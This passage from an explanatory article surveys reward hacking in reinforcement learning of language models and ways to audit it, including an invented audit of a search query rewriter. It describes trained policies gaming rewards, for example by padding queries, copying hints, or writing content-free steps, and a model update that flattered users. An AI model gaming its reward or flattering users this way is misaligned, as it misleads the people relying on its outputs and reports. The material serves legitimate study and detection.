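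| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

All of these runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, and the ordinary run still learned the loophole within about 50 updates. The penalty was a hundred times weaker than Bansal and colleagues', so there was little reason to expect it to prevent this.

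The projection clearly helped, but the table may make the benefit look more permanent than it is. The training settings imply about 95 updates per pass, so the last column describes the policy after roughly 190 updates. Deng and colleagues report that the versions with five and ten directions avoided the loophole until update 200, while the version with one direction avoided it for all 400. Using fewer directions gives more protection but restricts the policy's learning more.

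Nobody has reported trying this on a retrieval reward. To find the trusted directions, a trainer would need some examples of good queries or documents. It is also unclear whether those directions would exclude padding. Using a loophole is quite different from solving a problem, but adding a generic phrase to an image query is much like adding a useful detail, so both additions might move the weights in similar directions.

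### Designs and exploits compared

For several of these designs, the best evidence comes from mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer.

| Design | Exploit it makes less profitable | Where researchers tested it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank reward, with negative queries for documents | Generic padding | Image search, code search | Adaptation to one retriever |
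| Grammar and length terms | Stray words, overlong lists | Captions, emotion labels | Fluent text of normal length that is wrong |
| Penalty for copying the query | Returning the query unchanged | Query rewriting, with no gain in search quality | Trivial or harmful changes |
| Gate on the most trusted reward | Earning an easy reward instead of the main one | Mathematics, programming | Padding in correct answers; no signal if the gate rarely opens |
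| Gates for faithfulness and form | Dropping the user's words, messy queries | Query rewriting, with no gain in search quality until a rubric was added | Added words, guessed answers |
| Threshold on similarity | Stock texts and, if set high, vague ones | Tibetan, without a comparison run | Padding above the threshold |
| One payment per match | Repetition | Household and shopping tasks | Copying pointless steps |
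| Average of several scorers | Errors peculiar to one scorer | Mathematics, where accuracy still collapsed | Errors the scorers share |
| True answers for a few prompts | Persuasive but wrong answers | Mathematics | Whether it works for retrieval |
| KL penalty | Text the original model would hardly ever write | Mathematics and query rewriting | Ordinary padding, especially under GRPO |
| Trusted-direction projection | Shortcuts unlike the clean examples | Mathematics | Longer runs; padding that resembles useful detail |
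| Adversarial training of the scorer | Adversarial passages like those in its training | Text retrieval, with a small effect | New kinds of attack |

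## Checking what a trained policy has learned

Every hardening method leaves some exploits open, so a trainer still has to check the policy. This requires a measure that was not used in training, taken at several points in the run.

### When the reward keeps rising

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human ratings would have cost too much, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then trained a GPT-3 policy on a small model's scores and had the large model score the same answers. The small model's score kept climbing, but the large model's score, which they treated as the truth, peaked and then fell.

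Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. The true score was close to

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The whole gain is gone at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far. In these runs $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of updates, so by this formula a run that peaked at update 400 would be back where it started at about update 1,100. A trainer who measured only the start and the end would conclude that training had done nothing.

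Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, which makes the true score peak later and higher. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the initial policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work found no explicit law for the amount of preference data, so these curves can't be used to predict how many extra labels would delay the peak.

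*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) used a task with exact answers. A small Qwen model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, following a table in the prompt. The reward program checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. Over 20 rounds of GRPO, the average share of accepted answers rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. From another starting point, acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

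The policies had already learned this exploit before reinforcement learning, when the researchers fine-tuned them on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. The experiment therefore shows how quickly training can amplify an exploit the policy already uses, but not how often training produces a new one. In simulations with simpler policies, the change in correctness depended on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved throughout. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning.

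Moya and colleagues also proved that the training record alone can't reveal the problem in general. The prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be identical if every accepted answer were correct, so a monitor that sees only these can't detect that some are wrong. Some outside knowledge of correctness is necessary, though a small amount can help a lot. When the researchers checked about a quarter of the accepted answers, an average of 72 per run, and used the results to correct the updates, the policies ended with 95.2% correct. For a search policy, relevance labels can supply this knowledge, but labels used in training no longer provide an independent test.

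A gap between the reward and true-quality curves is weaker evidence of exploitation than a fall in true quality. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for reward then raises quality half as fast as reward, so the gap widens although quality never falls. The reward can also understate true quality. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), random errors in individual features made a verifier's scores too low, and the trained policy was better than its reward indicated.

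Overfitting can look like exploitation, but it has a different cause. Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* that an overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised policy also earns more reward on new ones. Computing the same reward on unseen queries therefore tests for overfitting but not for exploitation.

### Held-out scorers

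When labels are scarce, a trainer can check the policy with a held-out scorer, meaning an encoder, retriever or judge that never supplied the reward. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half and trained a separate model on each half. It then trained the policy on one model's scores and evaluated it with both. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, similarly recommends a panel of verifiers that the policy never saw.

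Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such a panel to follow training on medical questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 updates, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the answers met the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. On HealthBench, an outside benchmark, the policy improved until update 200 but had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450. With a stronger training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the benchmark score kept improving.

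Using only the criteria, the panel would also have missed that the trained policy's answers, though more complete, were longer, less relevant and less accurate. It preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the weight in the criteria was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and little was for avoiding errors, so better judges using the same criteria couldn't correct for what was left out.

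Testing a search policy with a second encoder is also inconclusive. If a gain disappears, the policy may have exploited the first encoder or legitimately adapted to it. Uzan and colleagues' document rewriters, for example, helped other retrievers in the same family but sometimes harmed those in another. If the gain persists, the two encoders may share a weakness, such as a preference for short texts that repeat the subject's name.

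A scorer that works differently from the reward is more informative than another encoder of the same type. This scorer could be a cross-encoder, a model that answers questions from the retrieved pages, or a person. The trainer also has to recheck the scorer on the trained policy's texts. *No Free Checker* warns that a verifier's measured accuracy holds only while new outputs resemble the ones used to measure it, and training changes the outputs.

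Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the criteria, had it write answers, and then measured the probability it gave those answers without the criteria. This measure tracked the panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other. The result is consistent with the proof about training records, which rules out only a method guaranteed to work on every task. The check assumes that the policy writes better answers when it sees the criteria. One could try the same check on a query rewriter by showing it the right page, but a rewriter that already favours generic phrases might still use them.

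### Rewording and deleting

A trainer can also change the policy's text and see whether the score changes. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Under Attack* with process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They trained a small Qwen policy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with scores from a model called Skywork as the reward. The reward rose steeply, but accuracy never went above about 4%. The researchers then had the policy solve new problems and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics.

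| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording lowered it by 0.169, so about 43% of the gain depended on style. That share is uncertain because Tiwari and colleagues don't report how rewording affected the reward for solutions from before training. If it lowered that reward by 0.05, the share would be (0.169 − 0.05)/0.395, or 30%. In a separate test, rewording ordinary solutions changed most scores by less than 0.1, but that test used a larger version of Skywork.

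Accuracy remained low, so even the part of the gain that survived rewording may not reflect better reasoning. The reward model may have given high scores to some of the wrong mathematics. In a run with another reward model, the policy soon wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which earned the full reward because it contained no mistake. A reworded version would also contain no mistake, so the rewording test would probably not detect the problem.

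Nobody has reported using this test on search queries or rewritten documents, so this is a proposal. A separate language model would reword queries from before and after training, and the trainer would measure the reward and recall. If the reward falls more for the trained policy's queries than for the earlier ones while recall holds steady, the policy has learned wording that raised the encoder's score without helping the search. If both fall, the wording was useful, as we would expect with BM25, which depends on exact words. For documents, the trainer would reword each rewrite, put it back in the index, and check its rank for queries it answers and queries it doesn't. People would have to confirm that the rewording kept the meaning.

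Rewording a query would miss most padding, because "atmosphere and mood" might become "ambience and feeling", which is just as vague and probably just as close to every photograph. The trainer has to delete such phrases instead, as Jiang and colleagues deleted injected answers. Deleting any words can change a query's score, so the comparison should include queries with the same number of randomly chosen words removed.

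### An audit of a query rewriter

Suppose a company trains a policy to rewrite employees' questions for a search engine that covers its 50,000 internal help pages. The reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the rewritten query and the right page. The company has kept 500 questions out of training, each labelled with its one right page, and has saved the policy at several points during training. All the numbers here are invented.

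| Measure | Start | Update 500 | Update 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the right page | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Cosine with the ten closest wrong pages | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Cosine with 1,000 random pages | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Recall at 10, training questions | 61% | 71% | 59% |
| Recall at 10, unseen questions | 60% | 68% | 57% |
| Recall at 10, unseen questions, second encoder | 58% | 63% | 55% |
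| Words per query | 9 | 12 | 17 |
| Repeated words per query | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Up to update 500, similarity to the queries rises more for the right page than for the wrong ones, and the right page's lead over the closest wrong page grows from 0.04 to 0.07. By update 1,500, the lead is down to 0.02 and even random pages have become much more similar to the queries, which is the pattern of score inflation.

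Recall on unseen questions rises by 8 points and then falls by 11, while the reward rises throughout, so the later part of training meets the definition of exploitation. Recall also falls on the training questions, which rules out overfitting.

The company should check that the fall isn't due to chance. Between updates 500 and 1,500, the right page drops out of the top ten for 80 searches and enters it for 25. If losses and gains were equally likely, the difference of 55 would be more than five standard deviations from zero. Between the start and update 1,500, the page drops out for 60 searches and enters for 45, and the difference of 15 is only 1.5 standard deviations from zero. The final policy is therefore clearly worse than the one at update 500, but not clearly worse than the untrained one.

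The early gain is 8 points with the company's encoder and 5 with a second encoder. The 3-point difference may be adaptation to the company's encoder, which is harmless as long as the company keeps using it. The later fall appears with both encoders, so it isn't specific to one of them.

**Length and repetition.** The queries have nearly doubled in length but are hardly more repetitive, which suggests that the policy is adding phrases. Two of the phrases that have spread most would suit almost any help page: "step-by-step guide" appears in 61% of the final queries, up from 2%, and "complete overview" in 48%, up from 1%.

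Deleting these two phrases from the final queries lowers their cosine with random pages from 0.53 to 0.43 and raises recall from 57% to 63%. Deleting the same number of other words at random lowers recall to 48%. The phrases were therefore raising the reward and harming the search. Even without them, recall is still 5 points below its level at update 500, so something else has also reduced it.

Two employees who know the help pages read 60 queries without being told which version of the policy wrote them. Half are a random sample, and half come from searches where the right page dropped out of the results. For the question "Can I cancel leave my manager has approved?", the final policy wrote "employee leave policy step-by-step guide complete overview". This query omits both the cancellation and the approval, and deleting the padding would not restore them. The readers also open the top results.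 For 3 of the 30 searches that lost the right page, they find an unlabelled page that answers the question, so the labels slightly overstate how many searches fail.

Readers can notice faults that no one thought to measure. Lambert recounts how an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model agree with almost anything users told it. The update had done well on benchmarks and in user trials. Expert testers had said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for this kind of flattery and released the update anyway, then withdrew it three days later. If readers find that a policy's outputs drop details, the company training it should count dropped details in every later version.

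The company can go back to the policy from update 500 and train a new one with a rank reward. It should measure recall again on fresh questions before relying on the 68%, because luck probably raised the chosen version's score a little on the questions used to pick it from several saved versions.

Other results would have pointed to other explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation | Further check |
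|---|---|---|
| Recall rises with the company's encoder but falls with another | Adaptation to one retriever | Do readers prefer the new results from the company's encoder? |
| Recall rises only on training questions | Overfitting | Does a fresh set of questions show the same? |
| Recall rises on average but falls where the model's own answer is wrong | Wrong guesses in the queries | Does deleting the guesses restore recall? |
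| Both encoders show a gain, but readers see none | A weakness the encoders share, or faulty labels | Does a cross-encoder see a gain? |
| Many different questions get the same query | A stock text | Do the questions have different right pages? |
| Repetition and recall both rise | Useful emphasis | Does deleting the repeats lower recall? |

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which published exploits a policy uses when trained against a given language-model judge, so that trainers can screen judges beforehand. The company could likewise screen a retriever with short trial runs, and use the results to decide which of these checks to run first.
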